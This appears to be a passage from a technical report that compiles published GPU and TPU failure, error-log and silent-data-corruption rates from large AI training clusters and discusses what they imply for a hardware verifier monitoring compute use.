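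Two of ByteDance's practices would complicate a verifier's work. When a job hangs and the cause is unclear, ByteRobust removes the whole group of servers that might be responsible. In a 9,600-GPU job that can mean eight servers, or 64 GPUs, though usually only one or two are at fault. ByteDance accepts removing the healthy ones as false positives because a quick restart matters more (Wan et al.). ByteRobust also holds back minor software updates and applies them during the next failure. An outsider would then see a chip failure and a change to the running code at the same time, and an operator covering up a forbidden change would produce the same pattern.

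### Two research clusters at Meta

Research clusters run many kinds of work instead of one very large job. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) covers 11 months on two Meta research clusters, with 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours on A100s. Fewer than 1% of the jobs used 4,000 GPUs, but those jobs took up 12% of the computing time.

Two clusters at the same company used the same type of GPU, but one had almost three times the failure rate of the other. The rates were 6.50 and 2.34 failures per 1,000 server-days, or 33.9 and 12.2 per million GPU-hours with eight GPUs per server.

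The rate also varied over time, from 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days on the worse cluster, or 13 to 91 per million GPU-hours. Some of the increases came when Meta's engineers added health checks that found previously unrecorded faults. This is awkward for a verifier, because an operator that improves its monitoring will seem to have a sudden rise in failures.

### Other chips and newer runs

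Google trains its models on its own accelerators, called TPUs. In an average supercomputer built from TPU v4 chips, 0.08% of the machines failed each day. Each machine holds four chips, so:

0.0008 failures ÷ (4 chips × 24 hours) = 8.3 per million chip-hours

On average, each machine in Meta's 32,000-GPU job caused an interruption on 0.23% of days, almost three times Google's rate. But a Meta server holds twice as many chips, so the gap per chip is much smaller, at 12.0 against 8.3 events per million chip-hours. Google's figure also leaves out failures of the links and optical switches that connect the machines, and it counts broken machines instead of stopped jobs.

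For newer TPUs, Google has published goodput, the share of time that goes into useful training, instead of failure counts. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, give 97% for Gemini 1.0, which ran on TPU v4, and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which ran on several groups of 8,960 newer chips in different data centers. Goodput does not convert into a failure rate, since it depends equally on how long each recovery takes:

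share of time lost = interruptions per hour × hours lost per interruption

A loss of 7% is about 100 minutes a day, which could come from ten interruptions of ten minutes each or a single interruption of 100 minutes. Future figures may be even harder to use, because Google Cloud now argues for measuring reliability across clusters of thousands of chips instead of machine by machine.

The lowest published failure rate comes from China, where the TeleChat2 language models were trained on clusters of 4,096 and 6,144 Huawei Ascend accelerators. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives an average of four days between hardware failures in the later stages of training, or 2.5 failures per million chip-hours on the smaller cluster and 1.7 on the larger one. It also lists 184 hardware failures, most often in optical modules (36) and HBM (33). At one every four days, 184 failures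 would take two years. The four-day average comes from a favorable period, and the list probably includes faults from the rougher early stages or faults that did not stop training.

Meta has tested at the largest scale, 98,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 33 per million GPU-hours. That is almost three times the rate of the 32,000-GPU job, which would mean a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. They do not explain why their rate is so much higher, and they describe the 18-minute figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another.

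At that size, a full restart takes about ten minutes, so with a failure every 18 minutes only 44% of the time would go into training. Meta's new method splits the job into copies of several thousand GPUs each. When one GPU fails, only its copy stops, which raises the useful share to 80%. The new method would also make failures harder for a verifier to recognize. A full restart leaves an easily recognized gap in the records of every chip in the job, but if only a few thousand chips stop while the rest continue, it looks more like someone borrowing part of the cluster for other work.

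### The published rates in one unit

| Run or cluster | Chips | Period | What counts as an event | Events per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Meta | 16,384 H100 | 54 days | Unplanned stop of the job | 19.7 |
| Later job, Meta | About 32,000 GPUs | About 10 weeks (inferred) | Unplanned stop of the job | 12.0 |
| Lablup | 504 B200 | 55 days | Recorded failure | 25.6 |
| ByteDance, longer job | 9,600 Hopper GPUs | 3 months | Incident that removed a server | 6.9 |
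| ByteDance, shorter job | 9,600 Hopper GPUs | 1 month | Incident that removed a server | 11.6 |
| Meta, research cluster 1 | A100 | 11 months | Failure, counted per server-day | 33.9 |
| Meta, research cluster 2 | A100 | 11 months | Failure, counted per server-day | 12.2 |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,096 per supercomputer | About 2 years | Machine failure | 8.3 |
| TeleChat2 | 4,096 and 6,144 Ascend | Later stages of training | Hardware failure | 1.7–2.5 |
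| *DumpsterCluster* | 128 V100 | 1 year | Incident that disrupted service | 51.7 |

The highest figure is about 30 times the lowest. The two records from Meta and the one from Lablup come closest to measuring the same thing, unplanned trouble in a large training job on recent Nvidia chips, and their figures fall between 12 and 26.

### Why the rates differ

Different definitions explain part of the spread in reported rates. Lablup's three counts for the same events differ by half, and ByteDance's figures include only incidents in which a server was removed from the job. Operators also differ in how thoroughly they check their hardware, and one that runs few health checks will publish a low rate and leave more faults undiscovered.

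Interruption rates also depend on the age of the hardware. *SIGMA* (2025) reports frequent disruptions and new types of failure that kept appearing in large jobs on newly introduced accelerators. TeleChat2's good reliability figures likewise come from the later stages of training, after the operators had tightened their inspections. But in ByteDance's two long jobs, failures became more frequent toward the end, which Wan and colleagues attributed to new code for longer texts and to a cluster that had grown more vulnerable after months of training. A verifier should therefore expect a fleet's normal failure rate to drift, and a single baseline measured at installation would soon be wrong.

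Some figures lack the information needed to compare them. In the conference talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) said that with more than 10,000 GPUs "a 0.01% failure rate is a daily guarantee." This makes sense if the rate is per GPU per day, which would be 4.2 failures per million GPU-hours. The figure is an illustration, not a measurement. A daily failure also isn't quite guaranteed, since with exactly 10,000 GPUs and independent failures, about 37% of days would pass without one.

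### Separating hardware from software

Meta attributes 78% of interruptions to hardware in both of its records, but that share depends on how one sorts the causes. For Llama 3, the listed causes give 78% if everything except software problems and network switch and cable faults counts as hardware, including seven unexplained timeouts. Counting the switch and cable faults as hardware, and the timeouts as unknown, raises the share to 85%. For the later job, causes that clearly involve a physical part make up only 60%. The share gets close to 78% only with less certain causes, such as host maintenance, silent data corruption and system reboots.

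A failure attributed to a particular part doesn't always mean the part is broken. Salpekar and colleagues trace a growing number of drive failures to a firmware bug that switched the drives to read-only mode. These were failures for the training job, but the drives' hardware was intact. Conversely, a kernel fault may be a hardware problem, since a bad part can crash an operating system.

In one month, ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had 92 incidents involving a hang, an illegal memory access or a NaN value. Engineers traced 45 to the infrastructure, which includes hardware and system software, and 47 to the users' own code. User code caused 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses, although that symptom sounds like a hardware fault.

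The label an operator chooses can also hide a cause almost completely. GPU memory errors make up 38.9% of faults in another study of ByteDance's clusters, whose results Lablup reproduces, but 0.3% of incidents in the ByteRobust table. Memory reliability can't differ that much within one company, so many memory faults probably appear in the ByteRobust table as CUDA errors, because that was the message the job produced.

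Hardware therefore caused roughly 15 to 17 interruptions per million GPU-hours for Llama 3 and 7 to 9 for Meta's later job. A software crash leaves the same gap in a usage record as a dead GPU, so a verifier reading usage records should start from the rate for all interruptions. That rate is far too high for a verifier checking serial numbers, because software crashes rarely lead anyone to replace a chip.

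### How often operators replace a GPU

Most failures do not require replacing a GPU. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites ByteDance's figure of 22.7% for the first kind, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training software fixed 73% of failures. These figures differ too much to safely apply either one to another fleet.

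In Lablup's record, Nvidia's error codes identified ten GPU failures. Nvidia's guidance called only for starting a new training session in two cases, and for resetting the GPU or rebooting the server in the other eight. It did not call for a replacement based on any of the codes alone.

In the one replacement that Lablup describes, a GPU needed more and more row remapping over 55 days, slowly at first and then so fast that the total passed 200 rows within about a week. The driver never reported an error, because the memory had corrected each problem itself. Then the server stopped recognizing the GPU, and staff replaced it. A verifier relying on error codes would have seen an apparently healthy chip replaced by an unknown one.

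No operator of a frontier-scale cluster has published a replacement rate for GPUs, so the evidence comes from three small fleets:

- **Delta**, the Illinois supercomputer, replaced six of its 1,056 GPUs in 2.5 years. That is at least 0.26 per million GPU-hours, or about 0.2% of GPUs a year. The true rate is somewhat higher because the H100s arrived later.
- **The *DumpsterCluster* fleet** replaced one of its 128 GPUs in a year, which is 0.9 per million GPU-hours or 0.8% a year. The paper's own figure of 6.25% a year counts eight failed devices, but five were host processors and two were network cards.
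- **Lablup's cluster** had the one replacement described above among 504 GPUs in 55 days. This works out to 1.5 per million GPU-hours or 1.3% a year, if there were no others.

These rates are based on eight GPUs in total, and the second and third rates are based on one GPU each, so the true rates could easily be several times higher or lower.

IBM's experience suggests that larger fleets may have higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many failures required repair by the vendor. The paper does not specify whether the percentage refers to GPUs or servers. The rate would be 27 to 68 failures per million GPU-hours if it refers to GPUs, or 3 to 9 if it refers to servers with eight GPUs. The lower range fits the other records much better, and it would include failures of parts other than GPUs.

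Operators remove machines from a job far more often than they replace GPUs. ByteDance's two jobs had 7 to 12 incidents per million GPU-hours in which they lost at least one server, while the three small fleets replaced 0.3 to 1.5 GPUs per million GPU-hours. Jouppi and colleagues describe optical switches in Google's newer TPU systems that can disconnect a faulty unit immediately, without anyone touching the hardware, and leave the repair for later. A registry of serial numbers should therefore raise fewer false alarms than a record of which chips are working on which job, if inspectors can tell a chip waiting for repair from one that has left the site.

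## Memory, processor and link errors, component by component

Interruption counts leave out most of what a GPU logs. A verifier with access to the logs would also see errors that the hardware repaired, errors on idle chips and errors that users' own programs caused. The most detailed public record of such logs comes from Delta, the Illinois supercomputer with the 19-hour memory repair. The final version of the Delta study, *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), covers 11.7 million GPU-hours, with 9.6 million from 448 A100s over 895 days and 2.1 million from 608 H100s over 146 days.

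Delta's A100s logged 14,821 errors and its H100s 1,821, or about 1,540 and 855 per million GPU-hours. Llama 3's training job stopped only about 20 times per million GPU-hours. Delta's users come from universities across the United States and run many kinds of programs, so bugs in those programs probably account for much of the gap. On Delta, only 3,359 jobs failed within 20 seconds of a GPU error, about one for every five errors logged.

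### The codes in the log

Nvidia's driver writes each error, with its XID code, to the server's operating system log. On a rented GPU, the message goes to the log of the customer's virtual machine, according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs*. The data center's owner may therefore not have the full record.

The codes change with the hardware. Nvidia's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* covers Ampere, the A100's generation, and all later ones, while older chips have a separate list. NVLink faults appeared as XID 74 on Delta's A100s but as XID 145 and 149 on Lablup's newer B200s. A verifier who searched only for XID 74 would have missed every link failure in Lablup's cluster.

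XID 110, which Nvidia's *XID Errors* calls a "security fault error", has the name most suggestive of tampering. Lablup does not list it among the codes its cluster produced, and Cui and colleagues did not count it, so its normal rate is unknown.

The table shows Delta's counts, with rates calculated from the GPU-hours of each chip type.

| Part | XID code | Meaning | A100 count | Per million GPU-hours | H100 count | Per million GPU-hours |
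|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 48 | Two flipped bits, detected but not repaired | 1 | 0.1 | 17 | 8.0 |
| Memory | none | Repeated single-bit errors at one address | 33 | 3.4 | 7 | 3.3 |
| Memory | 63 | Row remapping | 34 | 3.5 | 16 | 7.5 |
| Memory | 64 | Row remapping failed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3.8 |
| Memory | 94 | Memory error contained | 13 | 1.4 | 14 | 6.6 |
| Memory | 95 | Memory error not contained | 11 | 1.1 | 19 | 8.9 |
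| Processor | 31 | Memory-management error | 8,863 | 921 | 1,737 | 815 |
| Processor | 79 | GPU fell off the bus | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Processor | 119, 120 | GSP error | 3,857 | 401 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Processor | 122, 123 | Power-management unit not communicating | 77 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Links | 74 | NVLink error | 1,922 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **14,821** | **1,540** | **1,821** | **855** |

The totals count each uncorrectable memory error twice, once as an error and once as an attempt to remap a row. Delta's H100s are in GH200 modules, which combine the GPU with a host processor, so they may fail differently from the H100s in Meta's clusters.

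### Memory

The error-correcting code sets its check bits so that any two valid blocks of data differ in at least four bits. A block with one flipped bit is therefore still closest to the original, and the chip can restore it. A block with two flipped bits may be equally close to two valid blocks, so the chip cannot determine which to restore. Three or more flips can look like one, and the chip may then change the block to the wrong data without reporting a problem.

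Some server memory has stronger protection that can rebuild the contents of a whole failed memory chip from the others. GPUs fetch each piece of data from a single memory device, which makes the overhead of that protection too high to be practical, according to the Nvidia paper *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*.

Nvidia's driver treats two single-bit errors at the same address as uncorrectable, just like a double-bit error. On the A100 and H100, the recovery then goes through several steps:

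1. The GPU tries to end only the programs that were using the bad address. Engineers call this error containment. The driver logs XID 94 if it works and XID 95 if it fails, in which case the GPU needs a reset.
2. The driver marks the affected page of memory as unusable, so the GPU can keep working without a reset.
3. The GPU schedules a row remapping for its next reset, and the driver logs XID 63. If that part of the memory has no spare rows left, the driver logs XID 64.

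On the H100s, these steps kept the GPU usable after 92% of uncorrectable errors. Every job that ran into a memory error still failed. A verifier who looked only for XID 48, the code for a double-bit error, would have found one of the 34 uncorrectable errors on the A100s. The other 33 were repeated single-bit errors, which appeared in the log only as XID 63.

Delta's A100s had 34 uncorrectable memory errors and its H100s had 24, but the H100s ran for far fewer hours, so their rate was higher, at 11.3 per million GPU-hours against 3.5. Most of that 3.2-fold gap comes from the H100's larger memory, which is 96 gigabytes against the A100's 40. Per gigabyte, the H100's rate was only a third higher, and with so few errors, that difference could be chance. Despite the larger memory, the H100 has no more spare rows than the A100. Both chips allow at most 512 remappings, and the H100s had eight failed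 remappings while the A100s had none.

In an early version of the study, Cui and colleagues concluded from data on A100s and 400 cheaper A40s that memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU. The A100 counts in the final version still show memory errors as rare compared with GSP and link errors. But on the H100s, memory was the least reliable part, excluding errors that programs can cause.

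Delta's H100 memory also had a higher error rate than Meta's. HBM faults interrupted Meta's two large training jobs 3.4 and 2.7 times per million GPU-hours, roughly a quarter to a third of Delta's rate. Delta's H100s were in their first five months of operation, and a few defective GPUs would be enough to raise their count of 24. Meta also removes malfunctioning GPUs, which keeps their later errors out of its record.

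According to Lablup, Nvidia's threshold for replacing a GPU is reached once eight rows in one bank, a subdivision of the memory, have needed remapping because of uncorrectable errors. The Lablup GPU that disappeared from its server after 254 remappings never reached that threshold, because all of its remappings followed corrected errors.

### Processor

The memory management unit (MMU) translates a program's addresses into physical memory locations. If a program tries to use an invalid address, the MMU blocks it and the driver logs XID 31. A driver bug or a hardware fault can produce the same code. XID 31 accounts for 60% of the logged errors on Delta's A100s and 95% on its H100s.

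User code probably caused most of these errors. Cui and colleagues identified one hardware cause, the power-management unit, which controls the GPU's clock speed and voltage. When it stopped communicating, an MMU error followed 88% of the time. But the unit stopped communicating only 77 times on the A100s, which explains about 68 of their 8,863 MMU errors. ByteDance's engineers also traced most illegal memory accesses to user code, and Nvidia's standard advice for XID 31 is to restart the program. Some machine-learning software can skip the affected training step and continue, which may be why 26% of the H100 jobs that hit an MMU error still finished.

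Cui and colleagues left out two other codes, XID 13 and XID 43, because user programs usually cause them. A verifier could do the same with XID 31. Excluding it and counting each memory error once lowers the rate to 616 per million GPU-hours on the A100s and 28 on the H100s. But the verifier would then miss a hardware fault or tampering that produced XID 31.

Almost all of the remaining A100 errors involve the GSP or NVLink. The GSP is the GPU's control processor, and it times out when it does not answer the driver's requests. Of the 3,857 GSP errors on the A100s, 99% either recurred or left the GPU unusable, and 99% had no earlier error to warn of them. Firmware bugs can cause these timeouts. User code can also trigger them indirectly, since Delta's staff saw them most often during demanding machine-learning benchmarks.

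Delta's H100s had only three GSP errors. Cui and colleagues credit better drivers and tighter integration of the GPU with its host processor. Lablup recorded one GSP timeout on its B200s, or 1.5 per million GPU-hours, almost the same rate as on Delta's H100s. Both rates are based on very few events, but they suggest GSP errors are rare on newer chips.

A100s fell off the bus ten times, and H100s never did. At the A100 rate, the H100s would have had about two such failures, with an 11% chance of none, so their record is only weak evidence that they are less prone to this fault. Lablup's list of coded failures includes three such cases in a much shorter time, or 4.5 per million GPU-hours, and two of them were on the same server. User code is unlikely to cause this fault.

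Some failures leave no error code. Delta's staff recorded 27 A100 servers and nine H100 servers that locked up before the driver could log anything. These 36 cases matter to a verifier despite their small number, because an abruptly removed server would also stop responding and have nothing in its log. Cui and colleagues consider them negligible, which they are for a study of logged errors.

### Links

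NVLink protects data with a checksum, a short number that the sender calculates from each packet and the receiver recalculates. If the results differ, the link resends the data, starting from the last good packet. Random noise on the link therefore usually causes a short delay and does not corrupt the computation.

The A100s still logged 1,922 NVLink errors, and 42% of them affected two or more GPUs. Nvidia's guidance calls for a reset or reboot after such an error, but Delta's staff considered most of them harmless. Only 80 jobs encountered one, and 43 of those jobs failed. Some errors occurred on links that no job was using.

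The H100s logged no link errors. At the A100 rate they would have logged more than 400, so chance cannot explain the difference. Cui and colleagues tested the links and confirmed that they were working. They suggest that better hardware and drivers are the reason, and that Nvidia may also have changed what the driver logs. If so, a driver update could remove thousands of errors from a fleet's record without any change in the hardware, and a verifier comparing error rates before and after the update would see the errors suddenly stop.

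A network card can vanish from its server's operating system, or an optical cable can fail, without Nvidia's driver logging an XID code, because these links are outside the GPU. The Chinese company Alibaba found that 0.057% of the links between its servers and their nearest switches failed each month, not counting flaps, according to figures that Borrill cites. In a 30-day month this is 0.8 failures per million link-hours, so a cluster with 100,000 such links would lose 57 a month. Each month, 0.051% of those switches also crashed or had a critical error, and one switch failure can cut off many servers at once.

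### One fault, many log lines

A faulty GPU can log the same message over and over. To avoid counting one problem many times, Cui and colleagues merged identical messages from the same GPU if each came within five seconds of the one before. A GPU that repeated an error every second for an hour would log 3,600 messages, which would count as one error. If it repeated the error every six seconds, it would log 600 messages, and each would count as a separate error. In practice, lengthening the window to as much as 20 seconds made little difference.

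Merging removes repeated lines, but one fault can still produce many counted errors. The 3,857 GSP errors on the A100s affected only 31 jobs, probably because a hung GPU keeps timing out until somebody reboots the server. Counting affected jobs instead of errors reduces the GSP rate from 401 to about 3 per million GPU-hours, and the NVLink rate from 200 to about 8. Job counts miss faults on idle GPUs, so the number of separate incidents lies between the two counts.

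In an extreme case during Delta's testing period, an uncontained memory error persisted for 17 days in May 2022 and produced more than a million log lines. Even after merging log lines, the first version of the study counted 38,905 uncontained errors, 99% of them from one GPU. The final version covers the period from October 2022, after testing ended, and counts 11 on the A100s. Delta's A100s logged an error of some type about every nine minutes during testing and every 1.4 hours afterwards. A verifier who began monitoring when a cluster was installed would therefore start with about ten times the normal number of alarms.

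How often an operator reads its error counters also matters. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares Delta with two larger supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter. Together, the three had 10,693 GPUs and 67.8 million GPU-hours. The Delta and Perlmutter records include single-bit errors that the memory had corrected. The paper also counts an event each time a reading shows that a GPU's error total has risen.

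| | Delta | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 849 | 7,604 |
| Counters read | Every minute | Every hour |
| Repaired errors | 173,936 | 7,010,888 |
| Repaired errors per million GPU-hours | 23,800 | 153,000 |
| Events | 3,324 | 2,016 |
| Events per million GPU-hours | 454 | 44 |

Perlmutter looks about six times worse than Delta when measured by errors, but Delta looks ten times worse when measured by events. The difference in how often each system's error counters are read probably explains part of this reversal. If a GPU has errors throughout an hour, Perlmutter records one event and Delta can record up to 60. A treaty that set an alarm threshold for errors would have to specify how often operators read the counters.

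The repaired errors also came in bursts. One day in August 2023 produced 65% of the errors in Delta's record, while 71% of days had none. On both machines, about 4.7% of GPUs had any repaired errors. Double-bit errors affected fewer than 0.53% of GPUs on each of the three machines, but their rate on Polaris was more than 2,500 times Delta's. Zhu and colleagues found that the set of faulty servers changed over time. They also found no strong link between errors and temperature, power use or workload, so a verifier could not rely on heat or heavy use to explain a burst.

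### Two fault mixes

Delta is a university machine, so commercial clusters are a useful comparison. ByteDance's Minder system monitors about 1,500 servers with more than 10,000 GPUs. Lablup reproduces Minder's breakdown of faults and sorts its own 17 failures into the same categories.

| Fault | Minder, share of faults | Lablup, failures | XID code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory errors | 38.9% | 2 | Yes |
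| CUDA program errors | 14.6% | not counted | Sometimes |
| GPU execution errors, such as hangs | 7.7% | 1 | Often |
| Slow connection between GPU and server | 6.6% | not counted | No |
| Server unreachable | 6.0% | 2 | No |
| Network card missing | 5.7% | not counted | No |
| Errors in reading or saving checkpoints | 5.7% | not counted | No |
| GPU missing from server | 2.0% | 2 | Yes |
| NVLink errors | 1.7% | 5 | Yes |
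| Optical cable errors | 0.9% | not counted | No |
| Other | 10.3% | 5 | Varies |

At least a quarter of Minder's faults would leave no XID code. Minder's figures are shares of faults and cannot be converted to rates, because Lablup does not give the number of faults or the GPU-hours behind them.

NVLink faults were the most common identified cause of failure at Lablup, accounting for five of 17 failures. At Minder's share of 1.7%, there should have been less than one. Lablup's cluster had new hardware, and its operators relied on XID codes, which record link faults clearly but miss several of Minder's categories. Its NVLink failure rate was 7.5 per million GPU-hours, close to the rate at which Delta's A100 jobs encountered NVLink errors, so the raw count of 200 per million probably overstates the difference between the clusters.

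The failures also came from a small group of machines. Lablup traced ten failures to XID codes, all on seven servers. One server failed three times in six weeks, and another failed twice in one day.

### Slow chips with no error code

A fail-slow fault makes hardware run more slowly without stopping it, and a single slow server can delay a whole training job. The causes include degraded connections between a GPU and its server, and overheating, which makes a GPU lower its clock speed to prevent damage.

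Four of the 21 server failures that Lablup examined were of this kind. Operators did not have speed measurements for each training step, so they found slow servers only by noticing differences between sessions. They kept suspect servers out of the 60-server training job. Three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions over 73 days.

Operators usually excluded a server by giving it a small session of its own, so the scheduler would treat it as busy. This was an honest workaround, but it would worry a verifier, because the server is powered on, missing from the declared training run, and officially running something else. One server was isolated this way for all the time it spent outside the main job.

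Larger clusters seem to have the same problem. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow servers, which delayed them by about 35% on average. In another study it cites, slow workers affected 42.5% of training jobs and wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours. That study attributed the slowdowns mainly to software problems, such as work divided unevenly among the GPUs. A verifier therefore cannot assume that a slow job is caused by bad hardware or hidden work.

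Comparing servers may help. When a GPU fell off the bus in Lablup's cluster, its host processor went from handling about 300,000 interrupt signals per half minute to between 70,000 and 100,000, while the counts on other servers stayed steady. But none of 751 measurements gave a consistent early warning across ten failures. Even repeated NVLink failures on the same server looked different each time.

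### How long servers are out of service

Cui and colleagues put the availability of Delta's servers at 99.4% for A100s and 99.3% for H100s, or nine to ten minutes of downtime a day. They used the standard formula:

availability = mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

An A100 server logged an error every 154 hours on average and took 0.88 hours to return to service after a failure, so its availability was 154 ÷ 154.88 = 99.4%. An H100 server logged an error every 292 hours on average and took 2.2 hours to return to service.

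This formula treats every logged error as an outage, including MMU errors from buggy programs, an assumption Cui and colleagues describe as conservative. They also report that GPU downtime totaled 5,700 server-hours. Delta's GPU servers were in operation for about 2.8 million server-hours, so by this measure availability was 99.8%, with about three minutes of downtime per server per day.

The same figures give a rough idea of how often chips went offline. If the average outage lasted between 0.88 and 2.2 hours, 5,700 hours correspond to roughly 2,600 to 6,500 outages. Each server, with its four or more GPUs, would have gone out of service once every 18 to 45 days. This estimate is an inference, and a commercial cluster with fewer user bugs might have far fewer outages.

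Operators keep spare chips to cover such outages. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 608 H100s and found that it needed 31 spare GPUs, or 5%, to stay available 99.9% of the time. Shortening recovery from 2.2 hours to five minutes would cut the spares to 2%. A verifier should expect some idle chips beside any large job.

Replacing hardware can prolong an outage for reasons unrelated to the fault. After one replacement at Lablup, nobody renewed the GPU software licenses, so the servers could not rejoin the cluster and automatic restarts failed for hours. Lablup fixed this by switching to licenses that can move between machines. Governed chips that need permission to run could have the same problem after every swap, but transferable licenses would not suit them, because the permission is meant to be tied to a specific chip.

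### Racks of Blackwell and Rubin chips

Nvidia's newer systems connect far more GPUs through NVLink than the servers on Delta do. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs. Eighteen trays hold four GPUs each, and nine others hold two switch chips each. Each GPU has a link to all 18 switch chips, so one rack has 1,296 links.

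Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, wrote that the copper wiring behind the links in the earlier GB200 version of these racks was still not very reliable after extensive stress testing. Operators also complained that the tools for finding faults in the wiring lagged behind. When the analysis appeared in August 2025, nobody had completed a large training run on these racks. Patel and Nishball expected rapid improvement, so their account may no longer hold.

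No operator appears to have published failure counts by component for these racks or for the newer Vera Rubin systems. This gap is serious because Nvidia's signed firmware check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Lablup's B200s are Blackwell chips, but they sit in ordinary eight-GPU servers. If their NVLink failure rate also applied to a 72-GPU rack, the rack would have about five link failures a year. That rate is based on only five failures, so anything from about one or two to eleven a year would be plausible, even before allowing for the rack's different wiring.

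The rack design would also change how faults look from outside. If a switch chip failed and the rack kept running, all 72 GPUs would lose one-eighteenth of their link bandwidth at once. To replace one bad GPU, technicians would probably remove its whole tray, which contains four GPUs and two host processors. If they put in a spare tray, an inspector could find six new chips in the rack because of one fault.

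## Silent data corruption: causes and frequency

Almost every fault that Delta and Lablup recorded left a trace, even if only a server that stopped responding, but silent data corruption (SDC) usually leaves none until someone notices a wrong result.

The AI company Adept encountered silent data corruption while training a language model. Its engineers ruled out the other explanations and concluded that a calculation was going wrong in some part of the hardware that error-correcting codes do not protect. Some of the errors produced NaN values, which were obvious. Others changed the training loss only slightly, so Adept wondered whether similar errors had affected its earlier runs.

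### How a chip miscalculates without raising an error

Memory is fairly easy to check because it should return exactly what the chip put in. An arithmetic circuit produces a new number, so the chip has no stored copy to compare it with. The surest check is to do each calculation twice on separate circuits. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, says that this more than doubles the area and energy use of the circuits it protects. Makers of ordinary data center chips therefore leave most arithmetic unchecked.

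The simplest defect is a wire or storage cell stuck at 0 or 1 regardless of the input. Even this defect doesn't always cause errors, because the stuck value is sometimes the correct one.

Timing defects are harder to catch. A chip works in steps set by a clock, and each circuit has to finish its calculation before the next tick, when the chip stores whatever value is there. Designers leave a little spare time in each step. A thin wire or a weak transistor slows the signal and uses up some of that time, and if the signal arrives after the tick, the chip stores the wrong value.

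Whether the signal arrives late can depend on the numbers involved. In a simple circuit that adds binary numbers digit by digit, adding 1 to 01111110 changes a single digit, but adding 1 to 01111111 changes all eight. Each carry sets off the next, so the last digit cannot settle until the carry has passed through the others. If one transistor along the way is slow, the circuit can get the first sum right and the second wrong. Voltage, clock speed and temperature also affect how much time the signal has to spare. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026), a study with several Nvidia authors, describes such faults as permanent defects that produce errors only intermittently, at particular voltages or frequencies.

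Tyagi and colleagues list three sources of lasting defects: flaws that factory tests miss, weak structures that fail early in use, and wear. Factory tests miss many flaws because manufacturers regard more than a few minutes of testing per chip as impractical, and no short test can cover every combination of input, voltage and temperature. Mitra and colleagues estimate that Google has to replace about 5,000 of every million chips because of defects that factory tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500. Only some of those chips corrupt data silently.

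Researchers disagree about how much wear contributes. In *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of GPUs at ByteDance, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame gradual degradation. Citing the vendor's analysis, they suspect that months of intensive computation change the electrical resistance of the circuits. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including some that cause errors only after a period of use. They do not think chips are simply wearing out, because the failures come well before the end of a chip's expected life. Both explanations involve a lasting fault in the chip, and they may overlap, since a circuit that leaves the factory with very little slack can fail after only slight wear.

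### Lasting defects and one-off upsets

A healthy chip can also produce an error. Cosmic rays create showers of particles, and a particle that hits a circuit can flip a bit. The next calculation on the same chip comes out right. Engineers call this kind of error a soft error, or a transient fault.

Much of the older research is about soft errors. According to Mitra and colleagues, chip designers in the early 2010s saw radiation, unstable supply voltage and aging as the main threats to correct computing, and did not consider defects missed by factory tests a significant cause of errors. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020), which is typical of this work, estimates a GPU's error rate by putting the chip in a neutron beam and then flipping bits in running programs to see which flips reach the output.

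Operators of large data centers began to find chips that kept making mistakes. Google noticed the problem in 2016 and 2017. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes tests for silent errors on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines and reports that a single case could take months to debug. In one case, a computation error dropped rows from the output of a data-processing program. These early findings concerned server CPUs, and it was not obvious that GPUs would behave the same way.

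Cosmic rays remained a popular explanation for a while. In the first version of its report on the Gemini models, Google blamed "external factors such as cosmic rays" for machine failures in large training runs. Data Center Dynamics noticed that Google later removed the phrase without comment.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on GPUs. It describes AEGIS, a system that checks selected calculations during ByteDance's real training jobs. Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS caught 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three of those incidents showed up as a training failure such as a NaN loss. Every incident could be reproduced on the same GPU, although the next error took anywhere from seconds to days to appear.

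Salpekar and colleagues also found evidence against cosmic rays as the main cause at Meta. In a job that used about 4,000 servers, they traced all 37 interruptions that they classed as numerical errors or SDC to just seven servers. If cosmic rays had hit servers at random, nearly every interruption would have come from a different one.

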